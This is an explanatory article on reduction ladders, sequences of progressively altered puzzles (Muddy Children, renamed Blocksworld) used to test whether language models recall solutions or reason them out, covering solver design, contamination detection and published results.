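# Reduction ladders: testing whether a language model recalls a solution or works it out

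## What a reduction ladder is and what it is meant to show

A reduction ladder is a series of puzzles that tests whether a language model recalls a solution or works it out. The first puzzle is a famous one, and each later version moves further from its familiar form while ideally requiring the same logic to solve. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, March 2026) introduced the term and built its ladder on a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads.

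A correct answer to a famous puzzle doesn't show whether a model worked it out or remembered it. An interviewer who suspects that a job candidate has heard a brain-teaser before can change a few details and ask again, and a reduction ladder does this systematically. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy an "underdetermined proxy" for reasoning, since recall also produces correct answers. It describes two ways in which training text can spoil a test. The text may contain the test questions or close copies, in which case the test measures recall. Or it may contain so many questions of the same kind that a new one takes little thought. A model that has seen three school-maths problems of one kind may still have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it can solve the next by something like muscle memory. Both problems can affect a test that uses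 a famous logic puzzle.

### The Muddy Children puzzle

Three children, Anne, Bob and Cath, have been playing outside. Anne and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Cath doesn't. Each child can see the other two faces but not their own, and all three are perfect logicians. Both of these facts are common knowledge among them. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward.

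Anne learns from his remark that Bob knows there is mud, even though every child can already see a muddy face. Before he spoke, she couldn't be sure Bob knew, because if her own face was clean, Bob was looking at two clean faces.

Solving the puzzle by hand means listing every possible world, that is, every combination of muddy and clean foreheads for the three children, and striking out worlds as information comes in. AB is the world in which Anne and Bob are muddy and Cath is clean, A is the world in which only Anne is muddy, and so on. There are eight worlds: nobody muddy, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The father's announcement removes the world in which nobody is muddy. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats the same three children this way, and counts a round in which nobody moves as another announcement that nobody knows yet.

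In round 1, a child can be certain only if both other faces are clean. Anne sees mud on Bob and none on Cath, so she can't choose between B and AB. Bob can't choose between A and AB, and Cath can't choose between AB and ABC, so nobody steps forward. This rules out A, B and C, because in each of those worlds the one muddy child would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward. The remaining worlds are AB, AC, BC and ABC.

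In round 2, Anne has only AB left, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both step forward. Cath still has both AB and ABC. In ABC, every child would have seen two muddy faces, and nobody could have known in round 2 whether they were muddy. Anne and Bob did know, so in round 3 Cath concludes that she is clean.

The pattern holds for any number of children. Van Ditmarsch (2026) gives the proof by induction in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*. A single muddy child sees no mud and steps forward at the first request. Suppose that whenever there are *m* muddy children, they step forward at request *m*. If there are *m* + 1, each sees *m* muddy faces and expects those children to move at request *m*. When they don't, each concludes that their own face is muddy too, and they all step forward at request *m* + 1. The clean children step forward one request later.

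The puzzle can be solved with a rule short enough to memorise, that k muddy children know they are muddy in round k. A language model has had plenty of opportunity to learn it. Van Ditmarsch finds a possible ancestor of the puzzle in an 1823 footnote to Rabelais, about a parlour game with blackened faces. In Japan it is known as Dirac's Riddle, after the physicist Paul Dirac, who told it there during a visit in 1929. It appeared in a puzzle book in 1942 with three philosophers in place of the children, in a mathematician's miscellany in 1953 with three ladies in a railway carriage, and later with unfaithful wives, unfaithful husbands and wise men with spots on their foreheads. A standard textbook on the logic of knowledge builds its first two chapters around it. Swapping mud for hats therefore changes the familiar form only a little.

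### Reduction, memorisation and the ladder's prediction

In computer science, a reduction is a way to solve a new problem by translating it into one with a known solution. Gabay and colleagues apply this method to language models. A function *f* takes an instance *x* of some problem A and returns an instance *f(x)* of a known problem B. The solver applies the known solution of B to *f(x)* and uses the result to solve *x*.

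One of their own prompts is a good example. Ten gymnasts have finished a qualifying round. The coach gives each of them a sheet with everyone else's result and announces that at least one gymnast made the final. In round 1, the gymnasts who made it say that they know their own result, and the others say that they don't. If your sheet shows one finalist, do you know in round 2 whether you made the final? *f* reduces this to Muddy Children by replacing the gymnasts with children, the coach with the father, and a place in the final with a muddy forehead. You now see one muddy child, who knew at the first request. By the rule, only a lone muddy child knows that early, so you are clean, and in the original puzzle you missed the final. This solution doesn't list any of the 1,024 possible worlds for ten gymnasts.

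Memorisation is the limiting case of reduction, *f(x)* = *x*, in which the new puzzle is already the known one and the solver recalls the answer. Gabay and colleagues define it this way because they think the usual contrast between reasoning and memorising is too coarse for newer models, which may recognise a known puzzle in a form they have not encountered. Human experts do something similar. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988), a review of research on how people solve problems, summarises one hypothesis about expertise as the ability to "substitute recognition for search".

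The alternative is reasoning from the instance: deriving the answer from the facts that the problem gives, without a known template, as in the round-by-round elimination above. (Whether reduction also deserves the name of reasoning is a separate dispute, and nothing in the construction of a ladder depends on it.)

A ladder is meant to distinguish the two strategies by making the translation *f* harder to find, or impossible. It starts with a famous puzzle, called the seed problem, and each level, or rung, consists of variants that all differ from the seed in the same way. On the 2026 ladder, Rung I is Muddy Children itself. Rung II uses the gymnasts but gives one of them the name of a famous person, such as the singer Lizzo, so that general knowledge about the real person conflicts with the facts in the prompt. Rung III keeps the gymnasts but lets each of them know only some of the others'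 results, so the short rule about counting muddy faces no longer applies.

A solver that reasons from the instance should score the same on every rung, because it never used the familiar form. A solver that relies on reduction may do worse as the rungs get further from the seed, but if it finds the right translation for the gymnasts, it will answer as well as it did for the children.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier ladder with a similar prediction. It criticized researchers for inventing variations of test problems ad hoc, without any hierarchy, and set out three levels: the original problem, a mutated version that preserves the core logic, and a version with an added statement that revises something said earlier. It holds that a true reasoner should do as well on the mutated problems as on the originals. The top level deliberately changes the logic,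 so a lower score there can simply mean that the problem has become harder. A reduction ladder tries to keep the logic the same at every level.

### Two ways to keep the logic fixed

"The same logic" can mean two quite different things, and the prediction of equal scores depends on which of them a rung preserves.

An isomorphic variant is the original instance with its names replaced one for one, so the answer and every step of the solution correspond exactly. The ten gymnasts are an isomorphic variant of ten children with the same mud, the same announcement and the same replies. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses arbitrary labels in a puzzle about stacking blocks, where the relation "on" becomes "pred7" and the action "stack" becomes "act3". Formally, VanLehn calls two problems isomorphic if their states and permitted moves match one to one, so that whenever a move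 leads from one state to another, the matching move connects the matching states.

A same-method variant is one that the same general procedure solves, though the instance, the answer and the amount of work may all differ. Take the three children again, with the same mud, but let Anne stand where she can see Cath and not Bob, and let everyone know this. The father makes the same announcement. In round 1 nobody steps forward, as before. This time the silence removes only B and C. World A survives, because in that world Anne, unable to see Bob, couldn't have ruled out that the mud was his. In round 2 Anne has A and AB left. She is muddy in both, so she steps forward. Bob, who can see more than she can, has the same two worlds left, but he is clean in one and muddy in the other, and he stays where he is. He will stay there for good, since everything Anne and Cath go on to do fits both worlds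 equally well. (Cath works out in round 3 that she is clean.)

The solver still lists the worlds and strikes out those that the children's behaviour contradicts. But this puzzle is not a renamed version of the original, and its answer is different. Anyone who recites that two muddy children both know in round 2 will be wrong about Bob.

Earlier work drew much the same distinction in different terms. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024) separates "representational" changes, which re-encode a question but preserve its underlying logic, from "structural" changes, which vary that logic slightly or probe the intermediate steps. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes how to make what is in effect a same-method variant. In puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, it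 changes what one person says. The new puzzle must have a different solution but be roughly as difficult and solvable by the same principle.

Researchers also use the word "isomorphic" more loosely. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) calls two science problems isomorphic if the knowledge that one requires can be replaced one-to-one with the knowledge that the other requires. Its example pairs a question about the pressure of a gas with one about the acidity of a solution. Both are solved by recalling a formula, substituting the values and computing. But the gas question takes some multiplication and a division, while the acidity question takes a square root and a logarithm. Changing the names doesn't turn one calculation into the other, so the pair is closer to a same-method variant.

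A solver that reasons through every variant can still score differently on them, even when the same method solves them all. Suppose a solver never recalls anything and gets each step right 99 times out of 100, and any mistake ruins the answer. It will finish a ten-step puzzle correctly about 90% of the time and a fifty-step puzzle about 60% of the time, so its scores fall along the ladder even though it reasons from the instance on every rung. Gabay and colleagues defend the top level of their own ladder by pointing out that a solver working from first principles would follow the same procedure whether the agents see everyone or only some of the others. They are right, and they acknowledge that the partial view is inherently more complex, but a solver can follow the same procedure on both versions and still make more errors on one.

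Isomorphic variants avoid this problem because they take the same number of formal steps. But equal scores follow only if the variants are also equally hard for a solver that doesn't know the seed, and isomorphism doesn't guarantee that. For example, suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game is isomorphic to noughts and crosses, because the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of a three-by-three magic square. Yet few people who never lose at noughts and crosses would play the number game as well on first meeting it, because they would have to add numbers to spot threats they used to see at a glance.

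Psychologists have measured such gaps. VanLehn reports that changing the missionaries and cannibals of a well-known river-crossing puzzle into elves and men made no measurable difference to how people solved it. But some isomorphic versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, took people 16 times as long as others, about 29 minutes against less than two. VanLehn says it wasn't clear what separates the harmless changes from the ones that slow people down. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) observe in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?* that the isomorphic versions have the same formal structure, so the difference must come from the surface representation.

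A rewrite may keep the task the same and still make it much easier. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a rewrite to preserve the meaning, the constraints, the goal, and the set of correct answers with their format, without leaking the answer. It expressly allows the route to the solution to change, and one of its kinds of rewrite spells out intermediate goals that the original leaves implicit. On a ladder, a rewrite of that kind could hide a drop in performance that the change of story would otherwise have produced.

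### Why several rungs rather than one change

Many earlier tests made one kind of change to a familiar problem and checked whether accuracy fell. Gabay and colleagues contrast their approach with this search for perturbations that "break" a model. Suppose two models solve Muddy Children but fail a version about gymnasts with partial information. That test alone doesn't distinguish them. A tester can then add an intermediate rung, in which each gymnast sees everyone else's results. If only one model fails there, it was depending on details of the original story, such as the mud and the father. The other model can handle a new story but fails the harder version, either because the rule for counting muddy faces no longer works or because the problem requires extra bookkeeping.

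## Choosing a seed problem and writing a solver for it

A tester builds every rung from the seed problem, so the choice of seed limits what the ladder can show. The seed must have appeared in the models' training data, or they will have no solution to recall. The tester should also be able to state the seed formally, vary it by changing a few numbers, and check its one correct answer with a program.

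Fame is the easiest of these to find. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 25 base puzzles, drawing on Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections. It also includes riddles written with ChatGPT and edited by hand. A new riddle makes a poor seed for a ladder, even if models answer it correctly, because a model can't recall a solution that was never published.

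Many famous puzzles lack a checkable answer. In one, the solver must find the counterfeit among twelve coins, knowing only that it is either heavier or lighter than the rest. The solution is a weighing procedure, and different procedures work. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) suggests asking how many weighings are needed, which makes the answer a single number. Muddy Children already has a checkable answer. The tester asks one child, "Is your forehead muddy?", and for any given round exactly one of "Yes", "No" and "I don't know" is correct.

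The muddy children puzzle is also easy to vary. The tester can change the number of children, how many are muddy, what the father announces and who sees whom. The puzzle is famous, but some of its instances are obscure. The textbook case has three children, and the father announces "at least one of you is muddy". A version with ten children and "at least eight of you are muddy" is much rarer in print, and a model that knows only the textbook rule already has to adapt it. The lowest rung of a ladder should therefore include some textbook instances.

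### Testing whether a model knows the seed

Gabay and colleagues assume that Muddy Children appears many times in models' training data. This is reasonable, since the puzzle has been retold for two centuries, but a small model may still not have memorized it. A less famous seed problem needs a test of whether the model has memorized it.

The easiest test is to paste in the puzzle and ask for its name and standard solution, with no working. A model that answers "Muddy Children" and gives the rule has clearly seen the puzzle before. But a model may have learned the solution under another name, such as Dirac's Riddle, or learned the name and little else. Models also guess, so the tester should ask the same question about a newly invented puzzle to see whether the model names that too.

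In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first part of a published text and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with the first 40% of each of its riddles. But a model can sometimes guess an ending it has never read. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens with seven open-weight models and 500 well-known maths problems. The test flagged a problem as memorised if the model's continuation overlapped heavily with the true ending. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25.

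Anand also used problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, which none of the seven models could have seen. When the models received the first 80% of the text, they reproduced the ending exactly in 6.2% of cases. Competition problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and by that point only the request is missing. When the models received 40% or 60% of the text, they produced no exact matches. Anand recommends showing at most 60%, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, counting exact matches, and comparing the result with those for problems published after the model's training and for models from other families.

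The test can also miss a puzzle that the model did learn. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each of the same 500 problems, could complete 54.6% of them exactly. Anand tested a version of that model fine-tuned on another model's outputs and found almost no recall beyond what models from other families showed. Anand suggests that such a model may lose the ability to recite the problems but still benefit from having seen them, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

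Muddy Children has a further problem here because it has no fixed text. A version about philosophers and one about wise men have almost no sentences in common. A model could have learned the puzzle thoroughly and still fail to continue any particular version, so the tester should try several, all older than the model.

Many detection methods need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which commercial models often don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) describe a method that works without them in *Uncovering the Tells*. They ask a model for the next word at selected points in a document, once with similar documents placed in front and once without. The extra text tends to help the model predict unfamiliar material and to disrupt its recall of memorised material. On 11 models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with a score of 0.95, where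 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether models could recite the documents scored 0.73. Both scores are for whole datasets, using 100 documents from each. The signal from one document is much weaker, and a puzzle is only one document unless the tester collects many published versions of it.

A tester can search a model's training data if it is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for exact search of internet-scale text, separates cases where a question appears with its answer from cases where it appears alone. Finding a seed problem with its answer is stronger evidence that the model could recall the solution, since it can't recall a solution from the question alone. The tool's developers also found test questions that had entered the data because papers and blogs quoted them as examples. Gabay and colleagues print their gymnast prompts in full, so anyone who reuses those prompts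 should search for them too.

Exact search misses copies of a problem that contain small changes. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that tolerates replaced, added and missing words. Exact matching had flagged 338 of 2,564 test questions, and their tool flagged 36 more. They confirmed 29 of these by hand. One was a problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, which appeared in the training text with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19. Because the tool compares individual words, it would probably miss a problem whose story had been completely changed.

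In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of test questions. They converted the training text into numerical vectors that reflect its meaning, retrieved the nearest matches to each test question, and had a language model judge whether the two posed the same task. They found a copy of every problem in one set of programming exercises. The filters that developers normally use to remove test questions caught at most 6.5% of the copies. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The search covered only a 1% sample of the text from the model's initial training, so a puzzle it did not find could still have been in the training data.

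An English search for Muddy Children would also miss its Japanese retellings, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) presents evidence from Arabic that translation can hide such copies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination. For a seed problem, a positive result on any of these tests, with controls, is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

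### Writing down an instance

Gabay and colleagues describe each instance of the puzzle by a short list of parameters, (n, k, t, q, j, O). The letter t gives the type of announcement, "at least" or "at most". Once the tester has settled on "at least", five parameters remain:

- n is the number of agents, here children.
- k is the number of muddy agents.
- q is the announced bound, as in "at least q of you are muddy".
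- j is the round in which the tester asks the question.
- O is the observation matrix, a table of zeros and ones in which row i, column m holds a 1 if agent i can see agent m.

If everyone sees everyone else, O has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. For the three children in the asymmetric example, where Anne can see Cath and not Bob, it looks like this:

| | Anne | Bob | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
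| Anne sees | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob sees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cath sees | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For their top rung, Gabay and colleagues filled the matrix at random, ensuring only that the questioned agent couldn't see its own status. Any other agent with a 1 on the diagonal can see its own status and has nothing to work out. In their printed example, gymnasts 1, 3, 8 and 9 have a 1 there, and they are exactly the four who know their result in round 1. A tester who wants to vary only which other agents each agent sees should set the whole diagonal to zero.

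When every child sees all the others, the answer depends only on k and whether the questioned child is muddy. In the asymmetric setting, it also depends on which other children are muddy, so the tester has to store whether each child is muddy or clean.

### The rule when everyone sees everyone

With a full view, a short formula gives the answer. If a child sees m muddy faces, the total is m if their own face is clean and m + 1 if it is muddy. The father's announcement rules out every total below q. In round 1, then, a child can be sure only if they see q − 1 muddy faces, because the total must be at least q and so their own face must be muddy.

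If the total were exactly q, all the muddy children would be in this position and would speak up. When nobody does, everyone can rule out q, and the lowest possible total becomes q + 1. Each silent round raises it by one more. A muddy child sees k − 1 muddy faces and knows the answer once the lowest possible total reaches k. That takes k − q silent rounds, so the muddy children know in round

s = |k − q| + 1.

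The clean children speak up in round s + 1, after seeing the muddy children do so. For Anne, Bob and Cath, n = 3, k = 2 and q = 1, so s = 2, which agrees with the elimination by hand.

The absolute value covers the "at most q" case, in which each silent round lowers the highest possible total. The clean children then know in round s, and the muddy children know one round later.

The formula doesn't contain n. Ten muddy children who hear "at least eight" need three rounds, just like three muddy children who hear "at least one". A tester can therefore add children, which also adds possible worlds, without adding rounds.

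The formula fails when the bound carries no information, as with "at least zero of you are muddy" or "at most ten" said to ten children. For every possible world there is then another that differs only in the child's own face, so no child could know whether they are muddy, and their silence rules nothing out. Under "at least zero", the formula would still return k + 1 for the muddy children, when the correct answer is never. In *Muddy Waters*, van Ditmarsch (2025) makes the general point that puzzles of this kind need an initial announcement to make the agents' statements of ignorance informative.

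Other announcements need their own analysis. If the father says that an even number of children are muddy, every child knows in round 1 whether they are muddy, because their own face must make the total even. In *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, Gierasimczuk and Szymanik work out which kinds of announcement make the puzzle solvable for any number of agents.

### The general solver

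Once children see only some of the others, the formula no longer holds and the tester needs a program that goes through the possible worlds. It knows which children are really muddy, and works as follows:

1. List every world that fits the announcement.
2. For each remaining world and each child, gather the remaining worlds that would look the same to that child. If the child's own face is the same in all of them, the child would know their status in that world.
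3. Take the set of children who know in the real world. Delete every world in which step 2 gives a different set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each round before round j.
5. In round j, gather the remaining worlds that look to the questioned child like the real one. If the child is muddy in all of them, the answer is "Yes". If the child is clean in all of them, it is "No". Otherwise it is "I don't know".

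Suppose ten children can all see one another, all ten are muddy, and the father announces "at least eight". There are 45 ways to choose eight muddy children out of ten, ten ways to choose nine and one way to choose all ten, so the list starts with 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 worlds. In round 1, nobody knows whether they are muddy. In each of the 45 worlds with eight muddy children, those eight would have known, so the program deletes all 45. Nobody knows in round 2 either, so it deletes the ten worlds with nine muddy children. One world is left, and in round 3 every child knows. If only eight children had been muddy, those eight would have known in round 1. Only one world would produce that exact set of replies, so the program would have deleted the other 55 immediately.

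The program has to follow the actual replies, as in step 3, rather than assume that nobody knows yet. It can stop as soon as a round deletes nothing, because every later round would be the same. With ten children there are at most 1,024 worlds, so speed isn't a concern.

The wording of the father's request also matters. van Ditmarsch points out that some versions ask the children to step forward if they know *whether* they are muddy, and others if they know *that* they are muddy. With "at least one", the muddy children step forward in the same round under either wording. With "at most q", the second wording can stop the puzzle altogether, because the clean children are the first to know but can't step forward, so the muddy children never find out. A solver written for one wording will therefore give wrong answers for prompts that use the other.

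The tester can check the program against the formula on symmetric instances, then run it on the asymmetric trio as a second check. With Anne and Bob muddy, the program should start from seven worlds, go down to five after round 1 and two after round 2, and then stop with Bob still unsure. SMCDEL, a published program for checking statements about knowledge, can serve as an independent check because its Muddy Children example lets the user specify what each child observes.

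### Which round to ask about

The solver can give the right answer for any round, but the best round for testing is the pivotal round, the first in which the questioned child has enough information to know.

If the tester asks Anne in round 3 instead of round 2, the prompt has to describe the earlier rounds, including that Anne and Bob stepped forward in round 2. Under an "at least" announcement, the muddy children always step forward first, so a model can infer that Anne is muddy without reasoning about who knew what. Gabay and colleagues' prompts make this even easier because they include the words "the muddy children answered that they knew".

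Before the pivotal round, the correct answer is always "I don't know". Questions about these early rounds can catch a model that gives a different answer too soon, but a model that always answers "I don't know" also gets them right.

The March 2026 ladder asked about every round from 1 to 11. Each of its two lower rungs had 1,320 instances, which is the number of possible combinations for one type of announcement with ten agents. Sorting those combinations by the formula shows how few of them test the deduction at the point where it first becomes possible:

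| When the question comes | Instances | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pivotal round | 330 | I don't know |
| In the pivotal round | 100 | Yes or No |
| After the pivotal round | 670 | Yes or No |
| No pivotal round, because the bound is uninformative | 220 | I don't know |

About half of the questions come after the prompt has revealed the answer. Another 550 have "I don't know" as the correct answer, and a model that always gave that answer would score 41.7%.

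Asking only in the pivotal round leaves 100 instances. Under "at least", the answer is "Yes" in 55 of them and "No" in 45, so a model that always says "Yes" scores 55%. The "No" questions also keep a weaker form of the same problem. Cath's pivotal round is round 3, and by then Anne and Bob have moved and she hasn't, so a model that knows only that the muddy children move first can conclude that she is clean. The tester should therefore report the two kinds of question separately and give more weight to those about a muddy child, because in those questions no child has moved before the pivotal round.

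### Generating all the rungs from the same instances

Once the solver is written, the tester can make one list of instances and use it for every rung. Each rung has a template with slots for the characters, the hidden property, the announcement, the earlier replies and what the questioned agent sees. The solver supplies the earlier replies and the correct answer.

For example, one instance has ten muddy children, the announcement "at least eight", and a question about round 3. In the first template, you see nine muddy children, and in the gymnast template, your sheet shows nine finalists. In both, nobody knew in rounds 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "Yes". Because both prompts come from the same instance, the tester can compare a model's answers in pairs, and a difference between the rungs can't be due to one rung having drawn longer puzzles.

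Suppose a model answers 90 of the 100 pivotal questions correctly about the children and 80 about the gymnasts. It may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 20 and gained ten, in which case much of the difference could be chance. The two averages are the same either way, so they can't show which happened.

Pairing takes more care when the observation matrix changes, because the pivotal round can move or disappear. The tester keeps the agents, their statuses and the announcement the same, runs the solver again to find the new pivotal round, and drops the pair if there isn't one. The correct answer stays the same because in the pivotal round it is the agent's real status. The top rung of the March 2026 ladder can't be paired with the rungs below in this way. It had 374 instances of its own, all with the announcement "at most two", whereas the examples printed for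 the lower rungs use "at least two".

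## Changing the symbols while keeping the problem

The strictest kind of rung changes only the names. In Muddy Children, a tester might replace every "muddy" with an invented word such as "dax". The possible worlds, the rounds and the answer stay the same, so the result is an isomorphic variant. Most of the evidence about such rungs comes from planning, because researchers write planning problems in a formal language, where a program can safely replace a name throughout.

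### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning task in which a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange blocks on a table into a given pattern. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. If blocks a and b are both on the table and the goal is to have a on b, the plan is to pick up a and stack it on b.

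The usual language for such tasks, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), uses two files. The domain file lists the predicates, or kinds of fact that can hold, such as one block being on another, and states what each action requires and changes. The task file gives the blocks, the starting position and the goal. A conventional planning program uses these definitions, not the English meanings of the names. In one renamed version, the action "act1" on a block x requires pred1(x), pred3(x) and pred5. Afterwards pred2(x) is true and the other three are false. With some patience, a reader can work out that this action is picking up a block. Pred5 must be the empty hand, since it is the only fact that mentions no block, and pred2(x) must mean that the hand is holding x.

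In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld planning problems that replaces the usual terms with ordinary words that have unrelated meanings. For example, "pick up" became "attack" and "on top of" became "craves". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even moderately sized models could solve 60–70% of standard Blocksworld problems, but models without special training in reasoning solved almost none of the mystery version. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, solved 20–30% of it.

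Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their own comparison on 300 puzzles with four blocks each. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 40% to 2% and GPT-4.1 from 92% to 18%. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 96% to 35%.

### Renaming by degrees

Mystery Blocksworld changes all the names at once, whereas *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* changes them gradually. Its experiment is a reduction ladder, although the paper doesn't call it one. The researchers took 40 Blocksworld puzzles and replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the action and predicate names with meaningless labels. The blocks kept their names, and the shortest plan for each puzzle was the same at every level. A simulator ran the plans produced by the model Qwen 2.5-72B and rejected any that contained a malformed or impossible action or missed the goal.

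| Names replaced | Puzzles solved, of 40 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model never declined to answer. It lost puzzles because more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

Each of the 40 puzzles accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The model solved 11 fewer puzzles at the last level than at the first. If renaming had no effect, a gap that large between two groups of 40 would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries, so the results at the two ends very probably differ. The changes between neighboring levels are much less certain. The largest, from 25 puzzles to 19, would arise by chance almost one time in five, and the recovery at the end is a single puzzle. The same results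 fit a steady decline, a sudden fall near the halfway mark, or a fall that stops at 75%. The paper rightly claims only that the two ends differ.

To establish the shape of the curve, a tester needs several random choices of names at each level, not just more puzzles. Blocksworld has only nine names of this kind, four for actions and five for predicates, so replacing 25% of them means replacing about two. Replacing "stack" and "unstack" may well hurt performance more than replacing two others.

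Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this one. Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 35% of fully renamed ones, again with 40 of each. But the researchers had generated the two groups separately, so the second wasn't a renamed copy of the first, and one group may have been easier. Building a ladder from one list of instances avoids this problem. On the same two groups, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 40% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones, and the paper doesn't explain why the two models differed.

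### Stronger models and harder plans

Several studies had concluded from early results that language models can't plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested that conclusion on much stronger models and much harder tasks. They posted the paper in November 2025 and later updated it with newer models.

The study used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, up to 477, while the standard earlier test used at most five. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates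 and objects. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner. The best of the three conventional planners in the study solved 234 tasks.

The last two columns of the table below split the totals into two groups of domains.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
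| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

Every model solved fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, with losses ranging from all the tasks it had solved before to about one in seventeen. Under this renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the best conventional planner.

The split comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning, which Corrêa and colleagues could read. Although every name was a random string, the model often recognized the domain from its structure, for instance identifying a grid with things to push around as Sokoban. It consistently recognized the domain for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four.

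After renaming, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised (7% of its successes there) and seven fewer in the others (5%). If its score depended on recognition, it should have lost less in the domains it recognised. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from the small losses in the unrecognised domains that the model's ability can't be reduced to recalling domains. That seems right, since Gemini solved 134 renamed tasks in domains it never identified.

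The equal losses don't show that recognition was useless. In the first group, the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%, compared with 17% and 24% in the second group. Gemini may have avoided such a large loss there because it recognised the domains, or because it is a stronger planner. The study can't separate these explanations, because Gemini recognised the four domains so regularly that there is no good set of unrecognised attempts to compare. The counts are also noisy, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming than before, a gain that forgetting a solution can't explain.

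A model that recognises a domain can recall a method for solving it, but these tasks were new, so there was no published plan to recall. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks. This fits Gabay and colleagues' definition of reduction, because the model translates the random strings back into blocks and applies a solution it already knows. Renaming makes the translation harder to find, but a capable model can still find it because the isomorphic variant keeps the original structure.

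Changing the names can also make a model's reasoning longer, which accuracy scores don't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning became substantially longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). In the four-block puzzles that Kharlapenko and colleagues used, QwQ-32B wrote about 3,600 tokens on average with the ordinary names and 16,200 with the misleading ones. A tight cap on output can therefore cause wrong answers by cutting the reasoning short. The graded Blocksworld experiment allowed 2,048 tokens.

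### Respelling a language

Replacing letters takes more care than replacing names. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces letters in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the grammar and uses it to translate new sentences. A pupil has probably never seen the language, but a language model may have read enough of it to translate without working anything out.

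To remove this advantage, the researchers respelled the languages by swapping letters, and replaced each language's name with "Language X". They couldn't swap letters freely, because many of the rules depend on sounds. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel before it: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. So *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless), and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (without salt).

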